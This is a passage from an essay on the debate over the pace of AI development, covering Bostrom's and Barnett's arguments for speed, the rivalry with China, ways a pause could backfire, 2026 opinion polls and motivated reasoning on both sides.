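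Bostrom answers that the calculation shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that his later models consider more factors. He also thinks that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that a lottery with a few lucky winners is objectionable because its results are so unequal. The critic replies that launching can still be the best option under the later models even at a high risk, such as the 32% in the worked example.

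The comparison with surgery helps explain what is wrong with both offers. A patient may reasonably choose an operation with a 30% chance of killing them, but it would be wrong for a hospital to kill 30% of its patients to cure the rest, or to operate on people who have refused. Bostrom's calculation might help a willing patient choose, but it doesn't entitle a company to impose the risk on everyone else, so Häggström's point about consent holds even if the arithmetic is right.

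Several readers also complain that the paper gives too little attention to other ways of living longer. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, they would be less likely to die during 50 years of safety research than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. But someone who expects one has a reason for delay that doesn't depend on AI values.

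### Barnett's case for looking only at the near future

Barnett thinks an unaligned AI's future might be as good as a human one, but he has another argument for speed that does not depend on that view. He argued in January 2026 that people should judge AI policy by its short-term effects because those are the only ones they can predict. Even experts who have studied housing policy for decades disagree about what a new rule will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because they calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years, and Barnett sees no reason to think differently about AI.

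He also counts extinction, which would kill everyone alive. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He estimates that about 68 million people, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population, would die during each year of delay. If AI would have saved them all, a year's delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points to save more living people than it loses. One critic accepts this arithmetic but expects a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one point a year. The two disagree about what safety research can achieve, which a theory of ethics would not settle.

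Barnett thinks delay would achieve little because technologies such as planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use. People saw what went wrong and fixed it in the next version. This works as long as somebody survives the failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that anyone would. A reader objects instead that people find it harder to adapt when change comes very quickly. If society learns by using each new system, it may need more time between systems, which favours steady progress over acceleration.

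The appeal to predictability also weakens some of the case for speed, because a forecast that AI will soon cure most fatal diseases is about something unprecedented, even if it is about the near future. Barnett has a stronger argument against people who claim to know how a delay would affect life in a billion years. But people can predict that extinction would be permanent without knowing anything else about the distant future. Barnett answers that AI systems could carry on civilisation without humans, so the argument again depends on whether their future would be good.

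### Rivals

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). This argument is strongest if AI will obey whoever builds it. A government with obedient superintelligence could dominate its rivals, who would have reason to fear it even if they shared most of its moral views.

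If nobody could control the first superintelligence, winning the race to build it would be worth nothing to the winner. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people have no economic reason to build a machine that would ruin its makers, though they might build one by mistake. She also disputes that competition forces people to develop every valuable technology. Researchers paused early work on recombinant DNA to agree on safety rules, and countries have barely pursued human genetic modification even though it might make them more competitive. Her examples show that restraint is common, but few of those technologies promised a decisive military advantage. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI, and the great powers limited their spread but kept their own.

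The best reply to the argument from rivalry is for rivals to slow down together. The AI employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for the tools to do this because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. But China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

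Those treaties did not require the two sides to share an ideology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks of AI and the best ways to reduce them. They might disagree at first, but the paper predicts that beliefs about the risks will converge as the dangers become more apparent. Governments could then agree to slow down because they shared a view of the facts, even if their values remained far apart.

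### Pauses that make things worse

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues that a person can want slower AI and still oppose every pause that governments are likely to adopt. Its author thinks alignment research made little progress before 2020 because researchers had no general AI systems to study, and expects a pause to bring back that stagnation. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would leap forward when the pause ended. If governments did enforce a worldwide halt, the author estimates a roughly 30 to 40% chance that it would lead to tyranny, compared with a 1 to 2% chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe.

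With those numbers, a worldwide halt is clearly a bad idea. Someone who thinks misaligned AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a halt would create a 5% chance of tyranny, could reason the same way and support the halt. The author's low estimate of the risk from AI may partly reflect a belief about how easily AI systems learn human values, but the estimate of the risk of tyranny is a judgement about politics that depends heavily on what kind of halt the author has in mind. A critic points out that countries contained nuclear weapons fairly well through treaties and inspections, without a world government. The author allows that a treaty might be enough but thinks a successful halt would probably need something stronger.

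The worry about research has weakened since 2023, because a halt today would leave researchers with far more capable systems to study. The critic also says that most supporters of a pause want time to set up lasting rules, under which developers could resume once they had shown their systems were safe, and that hardly anyone wants a short pause followed by a return to full speed.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move AI work into secret military projects. A temporary ban could also become permanent, so that nobody ever received the benefits of AI.

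Better design can prevent some of these failures, but it often makes others more likely. A ban without a military exemption needs intrusive inspections, and a ban with a fixed end date may end before researchers have finished. Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, so such a pause would give researchers far less time than most supporters of a pause want.

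### People who do not fit the pattern

Several of the best-known participants in the debate hold views on speed that do not match their beliefs about convergence. If those beliefs determined views on speed, moral realists would tend to favour acceleration and antirealists delay.

| Person | Belief about values | Position on speed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Rejects moral realism | Acceleration | AI could soon save many lives, and delay would do little for safety |
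| Dai | Finds a strong form of moral realism plausible | A long pause | Nobody knows whether it is true, and a mistake could be permanent |
| Sutton | Doubts that there are universal values | Dislikes coordinated limits | Prefers decentralised cooperation to a common purpose |
| Bostrom | Thinks intelligence is compatible with almost any goal | Early development, then a brief pause, if only existing people count | People alive today are dying |

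Barnett and Dai are the clearest exceptions, since each takes the position on speed that the pattern would predict for the other. Bostrom's two papers on timing point in different directions because he changed whose interests he counted, not because the papers rely on different views of convergence.

Other people, such as the young Yudkowsky, fit the pattern well. The examples of a few prominent writers cannot show how common either case is, especially since people with unusual combinations of views attract attention.

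### What surveys say about pace

Hendrix collected five American polls from 2026. In every one, a majority thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Poll | Month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September | 77% want companies to stop (30%) or slow down (47%) until someone can evaluate safety |
| The Economist/YouGov | October | 71% say AI is advancing too quickly |
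| AP-NORC | September | 64% say AI is developing too fast |
| Fox News | January | 59% say the use of AI is moving too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | September | 55% want companies to stop (12%) or slow down (43%) |

The wording probably matters a good deal. Quinnipiac and CBS asked within ten days of each other, but Quinnipiac's question mentioned safety and found 22 percentage points more support for slowing or stopping, and more than twice as much support for a complete stop. Few people in either poll wanted companies to move faster (5% in Quinnipiac's and 7% in CBS's).

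*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the interviewees disagreed about how to govern it, and some thought that certain remedies might do more harm than the problem. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. The sample is too small to measure opinion across the whole field.

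The five polls' questions about speed did not mention moral theory, so we cannot tell from them whether moral realists and antirealists want different speeds. The reasons people give are often more practical. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, said he was most worried about losing jobs to AI, including his own. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, about as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

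Differences by political party are better documented. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold this view. Yet similar shares of both parties thought human control was highly important, so people who share that priority can still disagree about whether AI is developing too fast.

To test whether moral beliefs influence views on the pace of AI development, a survey would have to ask the same people about both, as well as how dangerous they think AI is and what they expect a delay to achieve. Suppose 30% of people who expect AI to become good by itself want faster development, compared with 10% of everyone else. If that gap disappeared among people who gave the same estimate of the danger, moral beliefs might still matter by making AI seem safer. But the gap could also arise because people who already thought AI was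 safe found moral convergence easier to believe.

### Choosing a moral view to suit a pace

People's preferred pace can also shape their moral beliefs. Grace describes several motives for wanting AI quickly that have little to do with ethics. People who expect AI to make long lives possible may not want to die just before it arrives. Some find the science fascinating, and others love technology and dislike sounding like Luddites. People with these motives may find it convenient to believe that AI will be good, that only existing people count, or that humans have no special claim to the future.

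Häggström thinks Amodei's ambition and desire for glory give him a strong motive to press ahead, and fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. He adds that intelligence does not reliably protect people from motivated reasoning. But Amodei later called publicly for slower progress, which is some evidence against Häggström's view, or at least shows that other motives can outweigh ambition.

People who want delay have motives too. A safety researcher whose career depends on alignment being difficult may be slow to accept evidence that it is easy, and someone who dislikes the AI companies may welcome a theory that implies their work is reckless. A motive does not make an argument wrong, but it gives people a reason to check whether they apply the same moral view when they dislike its conclusions. For example, someone who counts only existing people when arguing for faster AI should be willing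 to count only them when discussing climate change or nuclear waste. If someone supports a pause because of its effects over the next billion years, they should be willing to decide questions of housing and war on the same basis, or explain why AI is different.
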